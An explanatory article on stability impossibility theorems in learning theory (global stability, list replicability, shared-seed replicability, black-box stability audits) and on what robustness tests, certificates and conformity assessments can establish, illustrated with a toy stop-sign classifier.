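# Do impossibility results about stable learning limit what robustness tests and certificates can establish?

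## What does "stable" mean, and what do tests and certificates claim?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a photograph of a roadside object "stop sign" or "something else". In machine learning, nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. A training procedure, which theorists call a learning rule, works it out from labelled examples. Engineers want both the procedure and the resulting classifier to be stable, meaning roughly that unimportant differences in the input do not change the output. Mathematicians have proved several limits on how stable learning can be. Whether these limits prevent anyone from properly testing or certifying a machine-learning system depends on which kind of stability a proof is about and on what the test or certificate could establish in the first place.

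### The Copenhagen announcement

The University of Copenhagen publicized one of these results in a January 2024 press release, *New study pinpoints the weaknesses in AI*. The university wrote that researchers had proved mathematically that, apart from simple problems, it is impossible to create machine-learning algorithms "that will always be stable". In its example, a human driver ignores a sticker on a road sign, but an automated vehicle may go wrong because the sign now differs from the ones in its training data. Amir Yehudayoff, the professor who heads the group, explained that a stable algorithm's output should stay almost the same when the input changes slightly.

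Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) showed that multicoloured stickers on stop and speed-limit signs can make recognition systems in automated vehicles miss real commands or detect commands that are not there. *Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) concerns a different kind of stability, which does not involve altered images. A learning rule is stable in this sense if it produces exactly the same classifier when run twice, on two training sets drawn independently from the same source. *Replicability and Stability in Learning* proves that for some learning problems, no accurate learning rule can guarantee this with more than a small probability.

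The word "input" probably explains the mix-up. A learning rule takes a whole training set as input and outputs a classifier, and the paper's abstract uses "inputs" in that sense. A classifier takes a picture as input and outputs a label. Yehudayoff's sentence fits either reading, but the road sign example suggests the second, which is wrong. Even on the correct reading, his sentence only loosely matches the theorem. He describes a slight change in the input and "almost the same" output, while the theorem compares two entirely fresh training sets and requires identical classifiers. Chase and colleagues leave the approximate version, in which the two classifiers need only be close by some measure of distance, to future work.

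The University of Copenhagen also published the text with a different summary, writing that it is "not always possible to create stable algorithms". This claim is weaker and closer to the paper's result that some learning problems have no highly stable learning rule.

Yehudayoff was fairly modest about the work. He told the University of Copenhagen that his group had not worked directly on cars, though he thought driving was too complex for algorithms to always be stable. He said errors might be acceptable in a few very rare circumstances, but would be bad news in a large collection of them. The university's release adds that industry cannot use the paper to find bugs. Yehudayoff hoped it would provide a language for discussing weaknesses, which might lead to guidelines for testing algorithms and, in the long run, to more stable ones. His boldest suggestion was that the methods might show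 that a supposedly absolute guarantee in privacy software cannot hold, and where the software's weak points are.

### One small classifier, three kinds of stability

A toy version of the sign reader can show how the ideas differ. Suppose a camera reduces every roadside object to one whole number from 0 to 100, its redness. The classifier labels an object "stop sign" when its redness reaches a threshold. The training set has six objects: three stop signs with redness 60, 75 and 90, and three other objects with redness 20, 35 and 48. The learning rule sets the threshold at 54, halfway between the least red stop sign and the reddest other object.

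Suppose the camera is sent out again on the same streets and records stop signs at 58, 70 and 95 and other things at 15, 30 and 44. The rule then sets the threshold at 51. The two classifiers disagree only about objects of redness 51, 52 or 53, so for most purposes they are interchangeable. But under global stability, the property in the Copenhagen theorem, returning different classifiers counts as a failure, however similar they are. Chase and colleagues call a learning rule globally stable with parameter ρ if, for every data distribution, there is a single classifier that the rule returns with probability at least ρ. (A data distribution is the source of the examples, here the streets and how often each redness turns up on them.) The definition is interesting only if the rule must also be accurate, because a rule that ignores its data and always sets the threshold at 50 is perfectly stable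 but useless on most streets.

Algorithmic stability concerns a much smaller disturbance, which is removing one example from the training set and training again. Removing the stop sign at 60 widens the gap to 48–75 and moves the threshold to 61.5, so an object of redness 57 switches from "stop sign" to "something else". Removing the object at 20 changes nothing. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) gives a precise definition for learning rules that predict numbers. The rule is trained on n examples and again on n − 1 of them, with the same random seed, and both versions make a prediction for a fresh input. The rule is (ε, δ)-stable if the two predictions differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. This property depends on the learning rule, the distribution and the size of the training set. If "stop sign" counts as 1 and "something else" as 0, then for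 any ε below 1, a difference larger than ε means that the answer flipped.

The toy rule does well by this standard. On any streets where stop signs are always redder than everything else, only two training examples fix the threshold, the least red stop sign and the reddest other thing. Removing one of n examples at random therefore moves the threshold with probability at most 2/n, which is one in three for six examples and one in five hundred for a thousand. Even with a thousand examples, the threshold may still land one notch higher or lower on the next training set. Under global stability that counts as a different result, so a learning rule can do well by this standard and still do poorly by that one.

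The sticker example concerns input robustness. Training is over, the threshold is 54, and someone changes the object in front of the camera. To make a definite claim about robustness, an engineer must first fix a perturbation set, the collection of changes that the classifier has to withstand. Suppose the set contains every change in redness of at most 5. An object of redness 70 then stays between 65 and 75 and is still classified as a "stop sign", but an object of redness 57 can drop to 52, which changes the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a recent tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives a definition of the same form, in which a classifier is ε-robust at an input x if it gives the same answer at every point within distance ε of x. This definition does not involve training sets, random seeds or data distributions.

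So the theorem does not settle the question the sticker raises. A learning rule that returned exactly 54 every time would have perfect global stability, but a sticker would still make its classifier get a sign of redness 57 wrong. Returning 54 on one run and 51 on another counts as a failure of global stability, yet both thresholds classify a sign of redness 70 correctly under any permitted sticker.

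### Tests, proofs, certificates and paperwork

A test runs the system on chosen cases and records what happens. Its direct result covers only those cases, and any broader claim is an inference, usually a statistical one. In a black-box test, the tester can run the system on chosen data but cannot inspect how it works.

In computer science, verification means proving that a property holds for a whole set of inputs instead of running cases one by one. For the toy classifier, the one-line proof is that the sticker can lower a redness of 70 only to 65, which is still above 54. A real network reads thousands of pixel values, and there are far too many combinations of small changes to try, so a program called a verifier has to analyze them together. Brau and colleagues describe a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an input and a size of change, and either establishes robustness or returns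 "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms.

A robustness certificate is a proven statement that no change in the perturbation set alters a given classifier's answer on a given input. In the toy case, the distance to the threshold determines how large a change the certificate covers, so an object of redness 70 has a certificate for changes of up to 16 and an object of redness 57 for changes of up to 3. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that network verification gives a deterministic certificate, while randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote, gives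 a probabilistic one. The survey *SoK* (2020) explains that probabilistic methods have a small chance of certifying an input that is not robust.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A simple linear classifier has an exact certificate for every input, but those certificates may be too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

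Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified for the stated perturbation set. Suppose the toy classifier is tested on ten objects: stop signs at 57, 62, 70, 80 and 91, and other things at 12, 30, 41, 52 and 66. The object at 66 is a red awning of a kind that was absent from the training streets. The classifier calls it a stop sign and gets the other nine right, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. For changes of at most 5, the objects at 57 and 52 have no certificate. The awning has one but is misclassified, so it doesn't count either, which leaves a certified accuracy of 70%.

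That figure is exact for the toy classifier, but for a large network it is usually a lower bound, because a verifier may fail to certify an input that is robust. Attacking the classifier and counting the inputs on which the attack fails gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of them. The true figure lies between the two, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out.

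ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, limits the term to the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is an independent third party's statement that fulfilment of the requirements has been demonstrated, and verification is confirmation of a claim's truth by objective evidence. Computer scientists use the same two words, but in these institutional definitions neither has to involve a mathematical proof about a network. A note adds that a certification statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Its technical value depends on the requirements; if the requirement is a satisfactory test report, certification means that the product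 has one.

### For every distribution, for every input, with high probability

Much of the confusion about impossibility results comes from quantifiers such as "for every distribution," which requires a learning rule to behave well on every possible distribution of data. For a car, that includes streets that no city has. Chase and colleagues prove their negative result by showing that, for any learning rule, there is a distribution on which that rule is unstable. One such distribution is enough to refute a guarantee covering all of them, but the rule may still be stable on the streets where the car will actually drive.

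Certificates make claims about "every input in a set." Such a claim covers the changes that a sticker could make to one object, with the classifier fixed, and allows no exceptions inside the set. It doesn't cover inputs outside the set, so the certificate for redness 70 and changes of up to 16 doesn't apply if the sticker lowers the redness by 20.

A guarantee that holds "with high probability" allows exceptions, and its meaning depends on what is random. In global stability, the randomness comes from the training set and any random choices the learning rule makes. Kim and Barber's definition also treats the fresh input as random. In randomised smoothing, the randomness comes from the noise that the method adds to a fixed picture. In an ordinary test, it comes from which cases the tester drew.

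### What a run without failures shows

In an ordinary test of a sign classifier, a tester draws N signs independently from the streets. Suppose the classifier reads all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^N, and a higher failure rate would make it less likely. The tester can therefore exclude a failure rate of p or more with confidence 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula comes up wherever someone argues from a test with no failures.

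To exclude a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the tester needs N trials without a failure, where 0.99^N is at most 0.05. N must therefore be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is 298.07, as Process Excellence Network also calculates, so the tester needs 299 trials. A hundred trials are too few because a classifier that fails 1% of the time, or once in a hundred trials on average, still has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure.

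For small p the requirement is close to −ln(α)/p, where α is the accepted risk of a false pass, 0.05 in this example. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives this form and explains that, after a test record with no failures, either the failure rate is below p or the tester has seen something that happens with probability at most α. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that this particular classifier is safe.

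The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the tolerable rate shrinks. Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

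The formula is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any streets, but its conclusion applies only to the streets the trials came from. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the inference assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. The trials must also be independent, so 299 video frames of one stop sign count as far fewer than 299 trials. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the independence assumption approximate at best for software that makes successive decisions on the road. Somebody also has to judge each outcome correctly, which is difficult when the software brakes and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

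More data does not remove doubts about whether test outcomes are independent. In the model of *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), these doubts eventually undermine confidence in a system that never fails. A few isolated failures can let confidence grow again, because they make it less likely that the outcomes come in runs.

What counts as a trial depends on the kind of stability. For global stability, one trial means training twice on fresh data and comparing the results, so 299 trials of the six-example toy rule would use 3,588 labelled objects. For input robustness, a trial could be a randomly chosen sticker. If none of 299 such stickers changes the answer, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stickers chosen this way would change it. The sticker an attacker would pick may well be among those few.

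## What has been proved impossible about learning the same classifier twice?

Chase and colleagues proved that when training a system twice on fresh data produces two different classifiers, there is sometimes no better learning rule to switch to. In other cases, a poorly designed rule may be to blame.

Their theorems concern a class of classifiers, such as all the thresholds that the sign reader could use. They assume that the data distribution is realizable, which means that classifiers in the class can achieve zero error on it, or error as small as one likes. For any error tolerance ε, the learning rule must have a single training-set size n that works for every realizable distribution. This means that on each distribution, the rule returns some particular classifier with probability at least ρ, and that classifier has an error below ε. The global stability of the class is the largest ρ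 that rules can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, however small ε is. It matters a good deal that n is chosen before the distribution.

If an algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer 60% of the time, computer scientists can boost its reliability by running it many times and taking a majority vote. Chase and colleagues asked whether a rule that returns the same classifier 1% of the time could be similarly boosted to 99%. Their Theorem 1 shows that this is impossible in general, because for any positive number, however small, there is a class whose global stability is positive but below that number.

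### The two-point case

The smallest example has two kinds of sign. Suppose a red octagon means "stop" everywhere, while the meaning of a red triangle depends on the city. The class contains all four ways of labelling the two kinds.

A single number t between −1 and 1 can describe each city. Triangles make up a share |t| of its signs, and octagons make up the rest. Triangles mean "stop" if t is positive and "something else" if t is negative. At t = 0.3, 30% of the signs are triangles that mean "stop". At t = −0.3, 30% are triangles that mean "something else", and at t = 0 there are no triangles.

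For any learning rule and any training-set size n, let p(t) be the probability, over the training set and the rule's random choices, that the trained classifier labels triangles "stop".

Accuracy determines p(t) when triangles are common. A classifier that mislabels triangles has an error of at least |t|, which is too much if |t| is above ε. An accurate rule must therefore have p(t) close to 1 for t above ε and close to 0 for t below −ε. (Global stability by itself only requires an accurate classifier some of the time, but Chase and colleagues show that any globally stable rule can be made to fit its training data well at almost no cost in stability.)

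In between, p(t) cannot jump. A training set from city t contains exactly k triangles with probability C(n, k) · |t|^k · (1 − |t|)^(n−k), where C(n, k) counts the ways of placing k triangles among n examples. This probability changes continuously with t. However the rule responds to k triangles, p(t) is the average of those responses, weighted by these probabilities. The triangles' label flips at t = 0, but this causes no jump because a training set from that city contains no triangles.

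A continuous function that starts near 0 and ends near 1 must equal 1/2 somewhere. In the city where it equals 1/2, half of all training runs produce a classifier that labels triangles "stop". Any particular classifier either labels triangles "stop" or doesn't, so none can appear in more than half of the runs.

Since p(t) is close to 0 or 1 whenever |t| is above ε, the crossing must happen in a city where triangles make up at most ε of the signs. There, a classifier that labels octagons correctly is accurate enough however it labels triangles, so the accuracy requirement doesn't determine which label triangles get.

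For example, one simple rule copies the label it has seen for each kind of sign and labels any kind it hasn't seen "stop". In a city where triangles don't mean "stop", the rule gets them wrong only if the training set has none. This happens with probability (1 − |t|)^n, where |t| is the share of signs that are triangles and n is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, the probability is 1/2 when triangles make up about 0.69% of signs. With 1,000 examples from the same city, it falls to 1 in 1,024, so the rule is very stable there. But at that sample size the rule is unstable in another city, where triangles make up about 0.069% of signs, because the probability is again 1/2.

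More data can therefore make this rule stable in any one city, but no fixed amount will do so in every city. A designer might make the rule ignore triangles unless the training set contains at least ten, but the instability would then move to cities with about ten triangles per training set. Any accurate rule has to switch from its default to the data at some point, and it will be unstable in a city whose training sets fall near that point.

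### More kinds of sign

Learning the same classifier twice gets harder with more kinds of sign. The relevant measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The redness thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can give one object either label, but no threshold calls a less red object a stop sign and a redder one something else. The class of all labellings of d kinds of sign has VC dimension d.

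Chase and colleagues prove that a class of VC dimension d has global stability of at most 1/d. They replace the intermediate step of the two-point argument with the Poincaré-Miranda theorem, which concerns k continuous functions on a k-dimensional cube. If each function is at most zero on one face and at least zero on the opposite face, with a different pair of faces for each function, then all k functions are zero together at some point. For k = 1, this means that a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero.

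Suppose there are octagons and k other kinds of sign, so that d = k + 1. Each of the k kinds has a dial t_j between −1 and 1. Kind j makes up a share |t_j|/k of the signs, and its label depends on whether t_j is positive or negative, as before. Octagons make up the rest. All possible classifiers fall into d groups. Group 0 contains those that label all k kinds "stop". Group j contains those that label kind j "something else" and every earlier kind in the list "stop". Apart from a tiny correction term, the function for dial j is the probability that the rule returns a classifier from group 0 minus the probability that it returns one from group j.

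When dial j is at −1, kind j makes up 1/k of the signs and does not mean "stop". Every classifier in group 0 is wrong about kind j, so an accurate rule almost never returns one, and the function is at most zero. When the dial is at +1, every classifier in group j is wrong about kind j, and the function is at least zero. By the theorem, some setting of the dials makes group 0 as likely as each of the other groups, to within a small error. Each of the d groups then has a probability of about 1/d, and no single classifier can be returned with a higher probability than its group. With 101 kinds of sign, the highest probability that can be guaranteed for any single classifier is below 1%.

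Tolerating more error does not avoid the limit, although this argument needs ε to be below roughly 1/d. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that doing so gains at most a factor of about two, even for a rule that only just beats guessing. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) removed that factor, so 1/d is the limit for every error tolerance below 1/2.

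These proofs can be pictured by colouring each distribution according to the classifier that the rule returns most often there. In the two-point case, the distributions form a line segment whose ends must have different colours, so the colour changes somewhere between them. With more kinds of sign, the distributions form a higher-dimensional shape, and for topological reasons many colours must meet near a single point. The distributions around that point are too alike to be reliably told apart from a training set, so the rule has to divide its output among the classifiers those colours represent.

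### A short list instead of one classifier

Chase and colleagues also relate the stability that remains to a property called list replicability. A learning rule is list replicable if, for each distribution, there is a short list of accurate classifiers that contains the rule's output with probability as close to 1 as desired, given enough data. Their Theorem 2 shows that the global stability of a class equals 1 divided by the shortest list length that works for it.

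If three classifiers account for nearly all training runs, at least one of them must appear in nearly a third of the runs. Conversely, suppose that for every distribution there is an accurate classifier that a rule returns with probability 0.31. At most three classifiers can have a probability above 1/4, because four would add up to more than 1. A new rule can split its data into many batches, run the original rule on each, and keep only classifiers that recur in clearly more than a quarter of the batches and do well on held-out data. It will almost certainly return one of those three. So a stability of 0.31 can always be improved to nearly 1/3, but in general no further.

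For d kinds of sign, a list of d classifiers is enough, even though there are 2^d ways to label them. Chase and colleagues' rule draws a small cutoff at random. It copies the observed label for every kind whose share of the training set reaches the cutoff and labels the others "stop". With the kinds ranked from most to least common, the rule normally copies the labels of the first few and uses the default for the rest. That leaves d possible outputs, or 10 instead of 1,024 for ten kinds of sign. Sampling noise can break this pattern only if the cutoff falls between two kinds with almost equal shares, which a random cutoff seldom does.

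Someone can publish the list and check later training runs against it. If 299 independent runs all produce classifiers on the list, the formula for tests without failures excludes, at 95% confidence, a 1% or higher chance that a run produces a classifier outside it. An engineer could also examine every classifier on the list in advance. But the list is specific to one distribution, so a new city may need a new list.

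The list may also be too long to examine. Blondal and colleagues study classifiers that add up d weighted features and compare the total with zero, on data that keep a clear distance, or margin, from the dividing line. They normalise each input to length 1 and show that for margins below about 0.71, the shortest list has exactly d entries, so a thousand features means a thousand classifiers. A good margin keeps the data needed for ordinary learning from growing with d, but in this range it does not shorten the list.

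For finite classes in general, Chase and colleagues prove in the Borsuk-Ulam paper that a class of m classifiers never needs a list longer than 1 + m/2 (rounding m/2 down), and that some classes need a list that long. Those classes have an enormous number of possible inputs. In a single-author preprint, *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices*, Zhang (2026) claims an upper bound of 805 · ln(2m) · ln(2n) for m classifiers on n inputs. This would be a big improvement for large classes with a moderate number of inputs, but it doesn't help with the redness thresholds, because it gives a list length of more than 22,000 when there are only 102 thresholds.

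### Sharing the random seed

*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) had already studied a different way to avoid the impossibility. Its definition lets both training runs use the same random seed and requires them to produce identical classifiers with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is now the chance of failure. The paper calls this property reproducibility, and later papers call it replicability.

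The random cutoff shows why a shared seed helps so much. Suppose the cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5%, and triangles make up 2.5% of the signs in a city where they mean something else. Two teams each collect 100,000 examples. If each team draws its own cutoff, each has an even chance of copying the triangles' label, so the teams agree half the time. If they share a seed, and therefore a cutoff, they disagree only when it falls between the shares of triangles in their two samples. Those shares typically differ by about 0.06 percentage points, so the teams disagree about 1% of the time.

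This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. Every cutoff still has bad cities, where the share of triangles is almost exactly at the cutoff. But the cutoff is drawn at random after the city is fixed, and few cutoffs are bad for any given city. Chase and colleagues point out that the randomness is essential, since a rule that makes no random choices gains nothing from a shared seed.

Hopkins and Moran (2025) show in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that the shared random seed needs at most about log2(L) + log2(1/ρ) bits, where L is the list length and ρ is the failure rate. For a list of 100 classifiers and a failure rate of 1%, that is about 14 bits.

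The larger requirement is data. In the cutoff example, halving the rate of disagreement, ρ, takes four times as many examples. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that similar growth is unavoidable for the basic task of deciding which way a coin is biased, where the number of tosses must grow in proportion to 1/ρ². Ordinary learning from a finite class needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) proves that the number needed for learning with a shared seed can grow faster than that logarithm, even when a perfect classifier exists.

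Chase and colleagues also mention practical obstacles to sharing a seed, such as teams working far apart and seeds that nobody recorded. For some classes, even a shared seed is not enough, as the next part explains.

### Littlestone dimension and private learning

For the redness thresholds, Chase and colleagues describe a rule that is much more stable than the midpoint rule, whose answer changed from one training set to the next. Their rule needs a list of only two thresholds. It goes through the thresholds in order and stops at the first whose training error is below a small allowance, which rises slightly at each step. With enough data, the stopping point can vary only between two neighbouring thresholds. This may take an enormous amount of data, because with 102 thresholds and an error tolerance of 5%, the smallest difference between neighbouring allowances is about 2.4 in a million.

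If redness could be any real number, no list would be long enough. The VC dimension would still be 1, so this has to be explained by a different measure, the Littlestone dimension. It is the number of mistakes an opponent can be sure of forcing in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent names an object, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. The opponent may continue as long as some classifier in the class fits all the declared labels.

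With 102 thresholds, the opponent can force six mistakes by repeatedly naming a redness in the middle of the remaining thresholds, since each answer rules out only about half of them. If redness can be any real number, there is always another value in between, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever. Bun, Livni and Moran proved in 2020 that a class has positive global stability exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. A computer stores only finitely many values, so its thresholds always have a list of two, but the amount of data needed grows with the number of values.

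The Littlestone dimension determines whether a finite list exists, but it predicts the list's length poorly. Thresholds can have an arbitrarily high Littlestone dimension and still need a list of only two classifiers. Chase and colleagues, in the Borsuk-Ulam paper, give other classes of Littlestone dimension d that need at least 2^(d−1).

Bun, Livni and Moran were interested in global stability because of its link to privacy. A learning algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any result. A globally stable rule can be turned into a private one by training on many separate batches of data. Some classifier will keep recurring, and the algorithm adds a little randomness when it picks among the recurring ones. One person's record affects only one batch, so it hardly changes how often each classifier appears. Together with earlier work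 by Alon and others, this shows that the classes with finite Littlestone dimension are exactly those that an algorithm can learn privately under every distribution. Thresholds on the real line therefore cannot be learned privately or with a shared seed. Yehudayoff was probably referring to this connection when he told the University of Copenhagen that privacy software might have weak points.

### When no classifier is perfect

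The results so far assume that some classifier can label the data with essentially no error. Real data may not meet this assumption, since two people may label the same faded sign differently. In the agnostic setting, the learner's error only has to be within ε of the error of the best classifier in the class, however large that is.

Chase and colleagues proved in the Borsuk-Ulam paper that only finite classes have positive global stability in the agnostic setting. They suggested two ways to relax the requirement, and *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* (Blondal, Gao and colleagues, 2025) worked out what each achieves.

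One relaxation lets the list grow as the error tolerance shrinks. A suitable rule then exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, the same condition as before. Hopkins and Moran independently proved an equivalent result.

The other relaxation considers only distributions on which the best classifier has a small error, say at most 1%. Again only finite classes qualify, so nearly clean data does not behave like perfectly clean data. The proof takes a messy distribution and replaces 99% of its examples with copies of one fixed, correctly labelled example. This lowers the best error to 1% or less, so a rule that was stable on nearly clean data would be stable on the diluted data, which would give a stable rule for the original messy data. No such rule exists for infinite classes.

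### When almost the same is enough

Requiring identical classifiers is very strict. In the two-point case, the competing classifiers disagree only about triangles, which make up at most ε of the signs. More generally, if a perfect classifier exists, two classifiers with error at most ε can disagree on at most 2ε of the inputs. The instability in the theorem is therefore slight when measured by the share of inputs affected, but the label a triangle receives may still depend on the training run.

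This reassurance no longer holds with noisy labels, because two equally accurate classifiers may disagree about a large share of inputs. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, studied approximate stability, which the original paper had left open. They require only that two runs with a shared seed agree on most inputs. Every class with finite VC dimension, including thresholds on the real line, has a learner that meets this requirement.

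A weaker requirement applies to one input at a time. To meet it, the method trains many classifiers on separate data and lets them vote on the input. It answers "stop" if the fraction of votes for "stop" exceeds a random number that both runs use. Two runs then disagree only if that number falls between their two fractions. The method learns the labels of very common inputs directly, because a few unlucky draws on them could ruin the overall accuracy.

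The shared seed remains necessary even for approximate agreement. Hopkins and colleagues show this with two kinds of sign whose labels are noisy. The proportions of "stop" labels for the two kinds are the coordinates of a point in a square, and an accurate learning rule must follow the majority wherever it is clear. Each of the four possible classifiers has a region of the square where the learning rule returns it at least 10% of the time. These regions cover the square, and by the Poincaré-Miranda theorem, the regions of two opposite classifiers must overlap. In the overlap, two training runs without a shared seed give opposite labels to both kinds of sign at least 2% of the time.

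Hopkins and colleagues also return to exact agreement, but let both runs share a pool of unlabelled examples as well as a seed. Every class with finite VC dimension then becomes learnable, though the number of labelled examples needed grows with the square of the VC dimension. A moderate sample of unlabelled signs from the streets in question, which need not reveal the whole distribution, can remove an obstacle that no amount of labelled data could remove for all streets at once.

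### What a manufacturer can still promise

Suppose a manufacturer promises that anyone who retrains its sign reader on fresh data, in any city and with any random seed, will get the same classifier 99% of the time. If the underlying class has VC dimension 2 or more, no learning rule can keep that promise and also be accurate. The manufacturer could make a similar promise about one particular city, or promise that the classifier will come from a published list. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, the manufacturer could also promise that anyone who uses its seed and enough data will get the same classifier.

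A manufacturer that trains a classifier once and never retrains it makes no promise about what retraining would produce, so the theorem does not limit what anyone can test or prove about that classifier, with or without stickers. If the manufacturer retrains every month, last month's test results may apply to a classifier it no longer uses. The theorem does not establish how often retraining on ordinary data produces a different classifier, but *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same dataset may give very different predictions on a typical input.

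## Can a test or an audit establish that a training procedure is stable?

A customer whose supplier retrains its sign reader every month may want assurance about the learning rule as well as this month's classifier. Global stability is often too strong a requirement. Algorithmic stability is more modest, requiring only that removing one training example rarely changes a prediction by much. Kim and Barber asked whether an auditor who cannot read the code could establish algorithmic stability by experiment, and found this nearly impossible unless the auditor has much more data than the supplier trains on.

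Statisticians also have a reason to check whether a training procedure is stable. One common way to attach an error margin to a prediction is to retrain repeatedly, leaving out a different example each time, and the guarantees for this method typically assume algorithmic stability.

### What the auditor may do

As before, a rule is (ε, δ)-stable if removing one of its n training examples changes a prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ. Call the true probability of such a change δ*. The auditor has to decide whether δ* is at most δ.

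The auditor may resample the available data, simulate new examples or construct deliberately odd ones, choose the random seed, and use earlier results to plan each experiment. They may run the training procedure as many times as they like. The only restriction is that they can't look inside the learning rule.

Kim and Barber require the test to be valid without any assumptions, meaning that an unstable learning rule must pass with probability at most α, whatever the rule and the data distribution. Validity alone is easy to achieve. An auditor who ignores the data and passes 5% of all rules at random has a valid test with α = 0.05, but stable rules also pass only 5% of the time. The probability that a stable rule passes is the test's power, and a useful test has power far above α.

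### One comparison per dataset

In the simplest valid test, the auditor splits the labelled data into separate batches of n examples. For each batch, they train once on all n examples and once on n − 1 of them, using the same seed, and compare the two predictions for one fresh input. The rule passes if few enough of these pairs of predictions differ by more than ε.

The batches are independent, so this is an ordinary test of a failure rate. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a test that allows no failures needs 299 trials, as before, but each trial now uses up a whole training set. If the supplier trains on 1,000 examples, the auditor needs 299,000 labelled examples, plus 299 unlabelled ones to make predictions for.

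Even this is enough only for a rule that never produces a large difference. A rule with δ* = 0.005, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 batches without one only about 22% of the time. An auditor who runs more batches can allow a few large differences, but needs about 2,000 batches to pass such a rule 80% of the time.

This test looks wasteful, because it uses each example only once. One would expect a cleverer auditor to get more out of the same data. Kim and Barber's Theorem 2 shows that there is little more to get. For any valid black-box test,

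power ≤ α · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

where κ is roughly the number of separate full-size datasets that the available data can fill. (Precisely, it is the smaller of two ratios: labelled examples divided by n, and all examples divided by n + 1.) If κ is a whole number and δ* is zero, the simple test already reaches this limit.

Suppose the auditor has one full-size dataset, so κ = 1, and α and δ are both 0.1. A perfectly stable rule then passes with probability at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A test that passed rules at random would pass it 10% of the time. Two training runs are enough to reach the 11%, and ten thousand more on resampled data would not raise the probability further.

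How much this limits an audit depends on the size of the training set. With 300,000 examples, an auditor can learn a good deal about how a rule behaves when it trains on 1,000. If the supplier trains on all 300,000, then κ is 1 and the audit can establish almost nothing about the rule at that size. Good behaviour at the smaller size is encouraging, but a black box may behave differently on larger training sets.

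An auditor can reject a rule as unstable much more easily than certify it as stable. If δ is 0.01, a stable rule has at most a 1% chance of producing a large difference in the first batch, so seeing one there is already strong evidence of instability.

### The hidden example

The proof of Theorem 2 takes a stable learning rule and changes how it handles one special example, which Kim and Barber choose so that the audit has no chance of trying it. Such an example always exists when the data involve real numbers, because there are uncountably many possible examples and even an endless audit tries only countably many. The altered rule behaves exactly like the original unless a training set of size n contains the special example. In that case, it returns a classifier whose predictions are far from those of the classifier it would return with any one training example removed. The proof also alters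 the data distribution slightly, so that the special example occasionally turns up.

Suppose that n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and the original rule is perfectly stable. If the special example makes up slightly more than 1 in 9,500 of the data, just over 10% of training sets contain it, so the altered rule is unstable. But an auditor with 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of not having the special example among them, and then the audit goes as it would for the original rule. So if the original rule passes with probability P, the altered rule passes with probability at least about 0.9 · P. A valid test must keep this at or below 0.1, so P can't be more than about 11%. With κ datasets, the chance of missing the special example is 0.9^κ, which gives the general formula.

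No sensible programmer would write a learning rule with such a trap by accident, though a malicious supplier might write one deliberately. Most real learning rules probably don't contain traps, but an auditor who relies on this is assuming something about the code, so the test alone does not establish stability.

Reading the code can make stability much easier to establish. Suppose redness is a real number and stop signs are always redder than other objects. Anyone who knows the midpoint rule from the toy example can work out, without any data, that removing one of 1,000 examples changes an answer at most one time in 500. An auditor who has 1,000 labelled examples and one unlabelled one, but can't see the rule, could pass it with a probability of only about 5% for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Statisticians have worked out the stability of some other simple methods in the same way, including nearest-neighbour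 methods, which predict from the most similar training examples.

Kim and Barber find that the limit barely changes when auditors can inspect every classifier that the rule produces, and when the rule produces only linear functions or even constants. This is because the instability can be hidden in the training procedure, which the auditor still can't see.

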